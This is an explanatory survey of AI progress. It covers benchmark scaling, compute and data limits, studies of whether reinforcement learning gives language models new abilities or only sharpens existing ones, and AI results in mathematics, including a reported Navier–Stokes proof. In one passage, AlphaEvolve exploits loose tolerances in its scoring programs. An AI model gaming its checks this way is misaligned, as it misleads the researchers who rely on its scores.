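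In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view. He also suggests measuring AI progress by how many US jobs machines take over. A system that only plays Go would represent almost no progress by that measure, however strong it became.

### General models in 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. When its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but models clearly improved a great deal in those 14 months.

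Single tests give a poor picture of pace because they end at 100%. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, recommend a method called benchmark stitching, which puts many tests on one scale. Epoch uses it for its Capabilities Index. In its simplest form, the method assumes that a model with capability C gets a score of about

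1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a test of difficulty D, where a sets how sharply the test separates weak from strong models. It then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the available scores. With this formula, the same rise in C that takes a model from 50% to 90% on a test takes it from 90% to only 98.8%. Progress on each test therefore seems to slow near the top even when capability is rising steadily.

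The best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. The rise shows no sign of the slowdown we would expect near the human frontier under the first prediction.

But most of the tests behind such figures have answers that people already know. A model as good as the best mathematicians and a model far better than them would both score 100%. Both predictions allow fast progress up to that point, so these tests cannot yet show which is right. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that models are reaching top scores quickly because they have mastered what people know and can check, and that they will not move past people as quickly.

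High scores still reflect more than good memory. A new problem can require a model to combine methods in a way it has not seen in any text, even if the person who wrote the problem knows the answer. This is a demanding form of capture, but evidence of extension has to come from problems that nobody had solved. Models have begun to solve some of these too.

### Computing power, spending and algorithms

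Genewein and colleagues offer a simpler account of the pace that makes no use of the two steps. They multiply three yearly growth rates:

- Improvements in hardware have given about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year for six decades.
- Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade.
- Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given result by about a factor of 3 each year.

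Together these make 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, rounded down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Since the factors multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributes. Algorithms account for about 45% of the growth, spending for 38% and hardware for 17%, so even in an account based on inputs, algorithms matter at least as much as spending. Some estimates put the gain from algorithms as high as sixfold a year, which would raise their share to 58%.

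These inputs can explain fast progress without the two-step story, but the story could still be true. Imitation, self-play and search all turn computation into ability, and all work better with more of it. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to give two systems the same computing power and change only how they learn. DeepMind came close to doing this in StarCraft, but nobody has published such an experiment with the largest language models.

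How developers use their computing power offers some indirect evidence. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year, later stages of training, which often include RL on artificial tasks, have begun to match and overtake general training on text in the computing power they use. Epoch's index kept rising at a similar rate during this shift, though it should have slowed if text had been the main source of progress and RL a poor substitute. This suggests that RL has at least made up for weaker returns from text. But RL might do this by making models more reliable at things people already know how to do, so the steady rise does not show that models are finding anything new.

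Models also use more computation per answer than they used to. On some benchmarks, including one built from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, models typically go from about 20% to 80% correct when they use 100 times as much computation per answer. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 100-fold increase would take two years. Part of the recent rise in scores could therefore come from letting models think for longer. Genewein and colleagues expect these gains to run out fairly soon, because the performance of today's models levels off as they get more time. The gains can last if developers train the next model on the improved answers, much as AlphaZero did with its search.

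The largest uncertainty is spending. At the current combined rate, effective compute grows a hundredfold in about 1.9 years. If spending stayed level while hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, that growth would take about 3.1 years. Research may also become harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reply that if AI systems could do the research, developers could add hardware and have 18 times as many artificial researchers within weeks. But those researchers would still have to wait for experimental results.

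### The limits of human data

Genewein and colleagues distinguish two ways in which human data could hold back progress. One is the data wall, the shortage of text that Aschenbrenner wrote about in 2024. They cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. They think this could slow progress but not necessarily stop it, because developers can also train on simulations, the results of a model's own actions, and answers improved by running a model for longer. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse, so these methods need a way to select good material.

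Genewein and colleagues call the other limit the abstraction barrier, and it would remain even with unlimited text. Models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could arrive at general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. This resembles Silver and Sutton's argument about reasoning like people of past centuries. No one has run the experiment, and far too little text survives from before Newton to run it at full scale.

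AlphaZero is partial evidence against the barrier. It formed concepts such as material and king safety without human games, which shows that a network can develop abstractions nobody taught it. But people had already reduced chess to a board, pieces and exact rules. A physicist starts without these and has to work out which quantities are worth measuring. Any new concept would also need testing against the world, and faster computers do not speed up chemical reactions or living organisms. Genewein and colleagues conclude that this could limit progress in AI to the speed of experimental science. They still think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, because large groups of AI systems might achieve more than any single system.

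Toby Ord expects slower progress than many AI developers do. In July 2026 he gave 2038 as his median date for systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He thinks test scores do not settle the question, because nobody knows how many abilities models will still lack after they saturate the present tests. He also expects growth in computing power to slow, since part of it came from companies moving existing chip production to AI, which they cannot keep doing. The books and scientific papers published each year add little to the text that models have already used.

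Ord mainly doubts that the pattern will extend to skills that a computer cannot quickly check. Recent gains have been largest in mathematics and programming, where a model can try a problem many times and a computer can check each answer. A model learning to run a café in the same way might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord would expect fast progress in mathematics, so the rise on FrontierMath does not count against his argument. A similar rise in skills that take months of real experience to test would be much stronger evidence against it.

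## Language models: does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Like AlphaGo, language models first learn to imitate humans, in their case by training on human text, and then train with RL on tasks with a verifier, mostly in mathematics and programming. RL has clearly raised scores on such tasks, but researchers disagree about why. A model may be learning to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only be producing solutions more often that it already produced occasionally, which researchers call sharpening.

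A common training method shows why sharpening is plausible. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at a problem, and attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The method then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for that problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the model then learns nothing from the problem, although problems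 like this are the ones it would have to learn from to get past its present limits.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes saying that training "elicits" a capability if it makes the model more reliable at behaviour it could already reach, and "creates" one if it expands what the model can reach. Imitation and RL could each do either. To apply these definitions, researchers have to decide how many attempts a model gets before they call a solution out of reach.

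### Why the curves cross

Researchers usually test this with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the score on a test is the average over all problems. Since p is unknown, researchers make n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The unbiased estimate is

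pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and k = 3, the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Simply putting c/n in place of p would give 49%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. After RL, the model has a 90% chance per attempt on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

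| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 54.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 60.0% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 60.0% |

The trained model solves more than ten times as many problems on the first attempt, but further attempts hardly help it, because it either solves a problem almost at once or never does. The base model overtakes it at the eighteenth attempt. Training has made the model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but has also made it unable to solve 40% of the problems. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) interprets real curves in the same way. It treats gains that shrink as the number of attempts grows as a sign of sharpening, and gains that remain after many attempts as a sign that the model can solve more problems.

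### Evidence for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after RL. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six tests ranged from school arithmetic to competition problems, and the models had up to 128 or 1,024 attempts at each problem. The researchers also tested models trained for programming and for problems with pictures.

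The curves crossed in all three areas. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model did not solve.

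The team also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others at several stages.

| Training steps | First attempt, training problems | First attempt, new problems | 256 attempts, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, accuracy on the first attempt had more than doubled, while pass@256 had fallen by less than one point, which could be chance. Five other RL algorithms had similar results at this stage. Pass@256 fell clearly only later, when accuracy kept rising on the training problems but hardly improved on new ones. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps cover the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. This repetition may partly explain the later decline, and a larger and more varied training set might have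 led to a smaller one.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, had a different effect from RL. DeepSeek had trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions from its larger reasoning model R1, and this version stayed well ahead of the base model at every k tested. So pass@k can detect a wider range of abilities, and a network of this size can learn them. Ordinary RL lacked a source of solutions that the base model rarely or never produced.

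Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons why AlphaGo Zero did not run into this limit. It had far fewer options to explore than a language model does, and it did not start from a prior learned from human data. In a language model, they suggest, that prior keeps most attempts close to what the base model would write.

### Lucky answers

A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k at large k therefore measures chance as well as ability. The base model probably benefits more from chance, because its answers vary more.

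To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On a school arithmetic test, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they suggest that most of the base model's successes came from valid reasoning. The programming results support this, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

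*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32 to limit guessing. This makes the scores more trustworthy but hides rare abilities. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only a 28% chance of solving it within 32 attempts. Checking the reasoning works better than reducing k, though it takes much more work.

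In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues reduced the problem by testing models as agents that use software tools over several turns, and by checking intermediate actions as well as final results. They compared 14 pairs of open models, with 3 to 35 billion parameters, before and after "post-training", which covers everything developers do after the base model, including RL. With a simple prompt and a more forgiving way of reading their commands, the base models often overtook the post-trained versions within 128 attempts, even though web text contains few examples of this kind of tool use.

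The results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on WebShop, an online shopping test, look much like the invented example above. The base model solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, but it solved none of them every time and never solved the other 12.4%. After post-training, the model always solved 26% of the tasks, sometimes solved 30%, and never solved 44%. Larger Gemma base models generally needed fewer attempts to overtake their post-trained versions. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter base model needed only about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter one had still not overtaken its post-trained version after 128.

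Oh and colleagues also define a "sharpening tax", based on how much a model benefits from further attempts:

S(K) = Σₖ (pass@K − pass@k) / ((K − 1) · (1 − pass@1))

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. The tax is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128 it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and test. However, a positive tax does not always mean that a model has lost abilities. A model that solves the same tasks as before, but now on the first attempt, also benefits less from retries. The pass@k curves are therefore better evidence of loss than the count of 36.

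The comparison of published models cannot isolate the effect of RL, because developers had not fully disclosed how they trained them. The team also turned off the models' extended reasoning in the main tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran the RL themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Its first-attempt score rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but its pass@128, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 128 attempts, fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. When training used more random sampling on hard puzzles and less on easy ones, the first-attempt score was 61.1% and pass@128 was 69.7%. Much of the loss was therefore avoidable, although pass@128 was still lower than before RL.

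### Longer training

RL may need longer training to add new abilities. In 2025, Nvidia researchers introduced a method called ProRL and used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The method penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy, but periodically replaced that copy with a more recent version, so the model could gradually move far from where it started. The researchers reported that RL could greatly expand a model's abilities in areas where the starting model was weak.

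*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of ProRL's developers, tested this claim by comparing models question by question. A model that gains ten questions and loses ten others has the same average score, so the team counted the questions that both versions solved at least once, those that only one version solved, and those that neither did. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles.

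| Model after RL | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question about once in 8,000 attempts will sometimes fail to solve it in a second test. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain why the second ProRL model lost 175 questions and gained only 48.

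The losses do not rule out new abilities on particular tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring (colouring linked points so that no two neighbours match), the ProRL model kept its lead at the largest k tested. On another version of graph colouring, it solved 96% of puzzles on the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. By the pass@k standard, this second improvement is pure sharpening, but it is still useful in practice because few users would make 2,000 attempts to get one answer.

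ProRL also started from a model that had already been trained on R1's solutions, rather than from a plain base model. This distillation may have left RL fewer new problems to solve. ProRL differed from Yue and colleagues' experiment in its tasks and training method as well as its length, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of longer training.

In a more direct comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with either supervised training or RL. Supervised training maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve within 256 attempts on all six tests, while RL reduced it on four. On one test, the RL model solved more questions on the first attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but fewer within 256 attempts (55.2% to 66.9%). Here imitation expanded what the model could do and RL mostly made it more reliable, which is the reverse of what a simple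 reading of the two-step story would suggest.

### Problems that were out of reach

Most of these tests used kinds of mathematics and programming problems that were common in the base models' training data. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a task that a model could not do at all. They based it on Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for these factories, so no model could have been trained on solutions written in it. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept every tape that contained a given sequence of colours.

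Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below about 0.02%. RL that rewarded only complete solutions did not improve the model, as the GRPO formula predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. This helped at first, but the model soon stopped improving and still almost never produced a complete solution.

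The successful method first gave partial credit, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and by the end of training the model solved all the test puzzles.

This is the clearest example of RL making a model reliable at something it could not do before in any practical number of attempts. The success depended on a series of easier goals, as DreamerV3's did in Minecraft. The model also practised 742 puzzles from the same family as the test, so the result shows that it learned a new procedure but is little evidence of broader ability. In the team's other experiments, skills learned through RL carried over fairly well to harder versions of a task and to some new combinations, but poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

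Cai and colleagues used a small amount of teaching to get past the same obstacle. They had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find the problems it solved rarely or never. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and they trained the model on these solutions before starting RL. They repeated the process three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests was 9.8 percentage points above the starting models. With ordinary RL, it was 0.5 points below. A few examples can therefore make RL much more effective, but these came from a stronger model, so the models they trained did not get past the limit on their own.

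*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which the starting point also mattered. The model's reasoning carried over to a rare context only if its first stage of training had included at least a little of that context. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, adding a further stage of training before RL gave results 10.8% better than RL alone for the same total computation. This is consistent with the theory that RL requires too much computation when the base model almost never produces a good answer.

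### New combinations of old skills

A model might also extend its abilities by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that change strings of letters. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles every letter. A model that can apply both can work out g(f(cat)) by first getting "tac" and then "ttaacc". The researchers taught a model each function separately, under a meaningless name, then used RL on problems that combined two of them. The model could then solve new combinations, including some with more than two functions. Training it instead to predict the text of solutions from the same data did not have this effect.

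The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model had learned the basic operations for Countdown, but its RL training included only string problems. This suggests it had learned something general about carrying a result from one step to the next.

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found only sharpening because they tested problems the base model could already solve with enough attempts. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), a blog post about the paper with the same title, describes pass@k results that support this. The gap between the base and trained models closed as k increased on problems with one function, and to a lesser extent on problems with two. With three or more functions, the trained model kept a large lead. The same RL can therefore look like sharpening or like a new ability, depending on how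 hard the test problems are.

Later studies differ on what a model needs in order to learn this skill. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses Yuan and colleagues' string functions and also finds that RL greatly improves performance on combinations of different lengths. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of algebra problems, RL helped only if the model had first learned from examples of two-part chains. Without them, it made no progress on chains of three to five parts, even though it could solve each part separately.

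The difficulty of the first RL problems could explain this disagreement. Yuan and colleagues included two-function problems in RL, and their model may have solved some of them by chance. *Select and Improve* began RL with longer chains, which an unprepared model might never complete. Practising the parts alone is probably not enough. Yuan and colleagues' model did not learn to combine functions from single-function problems, and *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in almost all of its mathematics tasks. However, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combined tasks does improve the individual skills.

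The line between sharpening and new ability is less clear for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can create complex abilities by improving the simple steps they consist of. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete all 30 only about twice in 100,000 attempts, so in practice it can't solve the problem. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete all 30 steps 21% of the time.

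### Self-play with language models

Two systems from 2025 adapt AlphaGo Zero's self-play to language models. In Absolute Zero, one model writes and solves small programming puzzles, such as finding an input that makes a program produce a given output, and a computer runs the program to check the answer. The model earns the largest reward for writing puzzles it solves only occasionally, and none for puzzles it always or never solves. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Coder this way raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests by about ten percentage points.

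SPIRAL trains a model against copies of itself in simple zero-sum games played in text. After training only on Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 8% to 9% on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The game contains no mathematics problems like those in the tests, so the training probably strengthened ways of reasoning that the base model had already learned from text, but accuracy gains like these can't show whether training added new abilities or sharpened existing ones.

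*INFUSER* (2026) applies another self-improvement method to Qwen3-8B-Base and reports pass@k curves. On four mathematics tests, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every k up to 128. On a test of general reasoning, the base model caught up at k = 4. The mathematics results are encouraging, but some curves in Wu and colleagues' tests crossed only after many more than 128 attempts.

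Self-play is also harder to use with language models than in Go. Every game of Go gives a system practice at Go, but a language model that sets its own puzzles can keep improving at puzzles that are of little use for anything else. Automatic checking doesn't prevent this, because a computer can confirm that an answer is correct but can't judge whether the puzzle was worth solving.

### From small models to the largest

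Nearly all this evidence comes from open models with between 1 and 35 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot repeat the tests on the leading closed models, whose developers don't release the base versions. The arithmetic of GRPO is the same at any size, so a large model also learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. But a stronger base model solves more problems at least occasionally, so it can learn from more of them during RL. Large developers can also use all the remedies described above, including partial credit and worked solutions.

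The trend with size is unclear. Oh and colleagues found that larger base models generally needed fewer attempts to overtake their post-trained versions. In Wu and colleagues' tests, however, the 14-billion-parameter models lost few questions overall. The two studies used different tasks and models, and it isn't safe to extend either trend to a system many times larger.

The answer matters for forecasts of progress. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that if RL mainly sharpens, its gains should eventually plateau at a level that depends on the base model. Developers would then need better base models to make further progress. If RL does more than sharpen, progress would also depend on designing good rewards.

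But pass@k compares a model with its own base model, while the extension claim compares it with what people have already found. Suppose a base model would write a correct proof of an unsolved conjecture once in a million attempts, and RL raises the chance to one in ten. This is sharpening, yet the proof is new to mathematics. In the Manufactoria result, by contrast, the model gained a new ability, but on puzzles that people had designed. Sharpening could therefore be enough for discovery if the base model already gives some probability to ideas nobody has had and a verifier can recognise them.

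## Discoveries in mathematics and algorithms, where answers can be checked

In much of mathematics and computing, a computer can check a result that nobody has seen before. It can run a new algorithm and count its operations, or check every step of a formal proof. If AI systems can exceed human knowledge anywhere outside games, they should be able to do it here. Judging a particular case also requires knowing what the system learned from people, what it searched, and whether the result was new.

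### Searching for better algorithms

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind turned the search for an algorithm into a game. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of numbers, and Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. DeepMind's program, AlphaTensor, starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. A shorter game therefore gives an algorithm with fewer multiplications. AlphaTensor used the same kind of search and training as AlphaZero and was not given any known fast algorithms. It found a method with 47 multiplications for arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Kauers and Moosbauer soon used a conventional search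 to improve another of its results, for 5 × 5 matrices, from 96 multiplications to 95.

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2023, uses a language model to write short programs that each build a mathematical object. An evaluator scores the objects, and the best programs go back into the model's prompt as examples to improve on. One test was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid, three points wide in every dimension, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. It found this set through search, using knowledge of programming that the model had learned from human data.

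DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) does the same with stronger models and longer programs. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Methods with fewer multiplications already existed for ordinary numbers, but they fail when the entries are themselves matrices, as they are when programs speed up the multiplication of large matrices by splitting them into blocks. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by splitting them into 4 × 4 blocks six times takes 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, about 12% fewer. In the first set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

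Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in a longer study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It rediscovered the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. It did poorly on some, including a problem about estimating the number of primes, where it made little use of the structure of whole numbers even with expert hints. It also exploited loose tolerances in the scoring programs, so the researchers had to tighten them. A scoring program written for one problem is less dependable than the rules of Go, because nobody has tested it against an intensive search before.

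DiscoRL, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, searched for a learning rule. Agents play many games while a second network takes in their predictions, actions and rewards and produces the targets they learn from. Training adjusts the second network so that the agents earn higher scores. The resulting rule outperformed the leading human-designed ones on 57 Atari games, and a version discovered on a wider range of games also did well on games that were not used in the search. People still chose the games and the general form of the rule, including a prediction of each action's value. The game score was the verifier, so the result shows that a machine can improve on human methods for designing game-playing agents, but it provides little evidence about learning where no score exists.

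### Few moves, long solutions

The Andrews–Curtis conjecture, from 1965, concerns ways of describing a group, a kind of algebraic system, using symbols and equations. Some complicated descriptions define the simplest group, which has only one element. The conjecture is that whenever such a description has as many equations as symbols, three kinds of simple move can reduce it to an obvious form. With two symbols, there are only 12 moves to choose from at each turn, far fewer than in Go. But an equation may have to grow much longer before it can shrink, and a learning program gets no clear signal that it is making progress.

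Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2024), led from the California Institute of Technology, used the conjecture as a case study in *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*. They tested search methods on 1,190 descriptions from a known family of possible counterexamples. Breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences of moves before longer ones, solved 278. A greedy search, which always continued from the shortest description found so far, solved 533. Their RL agent solved more than breadth-first search but fewer than greedy search. The team also ruled out some possible counterexamples that had been unresolved for about 25 years by combining such searches with ordinary mathematical argument.

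Anyone can check a solution by replaying the moves. A failed search proves nothing, because a longer one might have succeeded, so the method can rule out possible counterexamples but cannot confirm one. The results also show that a problem with few possible moves can still be hard for RL. An agent with only 12 moves to choose from did worse than a simple greedy search. AlphaTensor improved on the best known method without human examples, even though a move in its 4 × 4 game with zeros and ones consists of three lists of 16 digits, which gives 2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, possibilities.

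### From competition problems to open ones

Checking proofs requires a verifier that works across many problems, rather than a separate score for each one. Most of the work described here uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every inference against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written the kernel independently in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in the others.

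AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, builds a proof in Lean one step at a time. After each step, Lean shows what remains to be proved, and AlphaProof uses a tree search to choose the next step. For practice, it was given some 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. A bad translation did little harm, because AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving the resulting statement. For the hardest problems, it generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants had solved, though it took up to three days. Another DeepMind program solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to silver-medal level.

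The people who set those problems knew the answers, so the medal is evidence that AI can capture what experts already know. More recently, models have solved open problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved question in the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test. Epoch AI assembled a separate set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The same model solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts.

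### What OpenAI proved about fluids

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger result, about the equations that engineers and forecasters use to describe moving fluids. For a fluid with velocity u and pressure p, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

The left side is the acceleration of a small portion of fluid, ν is the viscosity, which smooths out differences in speed, and f is an outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems.

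The Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four results that would count as a solution. A and B would show that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D would show that a fluid's smoothness can break down, with a smooth outside force allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove both C and D. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a thin vortex that stretches and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

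If a force is allowed, one can choase almost any flow and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. But a flow whose speed becomes infinite usually requires an infinite force, which isn't allowed. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity must each become enormous yet cancel so exactly that the remaining force is smooth. The agents had to find a flow with this property and prove that the property holds.

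About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. They were copies of an unreleased model and could read a stored copy of the internet and run programs. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens. The paper reporting the result is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. At about 800 tokens a page, that is roughly one token for every million the agents produced. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

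The agents had help from OpenAI's researchers, who chose the problems and gave each of the four official statements to separate groups of agents. About 100 agents then solved an easier question, showing that an unforced fluid without viscosity can develop a singularity. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, and told them about the solution to the easier question. The researchers later used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

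The agents also built on recent human work. In a statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI claims solution to “Millennium Prize Math Problem” in just 88 hours*, the American Mathematical Society traces the result through breakthroughs by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, then AI-assisted work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Alpöge and Buckmaster had released singularity results for related equations a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster asked whether the company had drawn on drafts the pair kept in its coding tool. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before its release, and recognises the pair's priority on one of the related equations.

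### What outsiders confirmed

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians had confidence in the result on the first day because Lean had verified the proof. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and called the institute's own review "deliberately unhurried". The institute's rules require a solution to have been published for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

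Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team then compared the Lean code with the paper and found that the two contain different proofs. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen says he thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs. The formal proof therefore supports the theorem but does not show that the paper's proof is correct, and the paper is what mathematicians would naturally read to understand why the theorem is true.

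OpenAI's proof also does not settle what happens when no outside force acts. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that even then a fluid can develop a singularity, meaning that its flow does not always stay smooth. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not yet released a file of numerical data that people outside the team need to check a key step.

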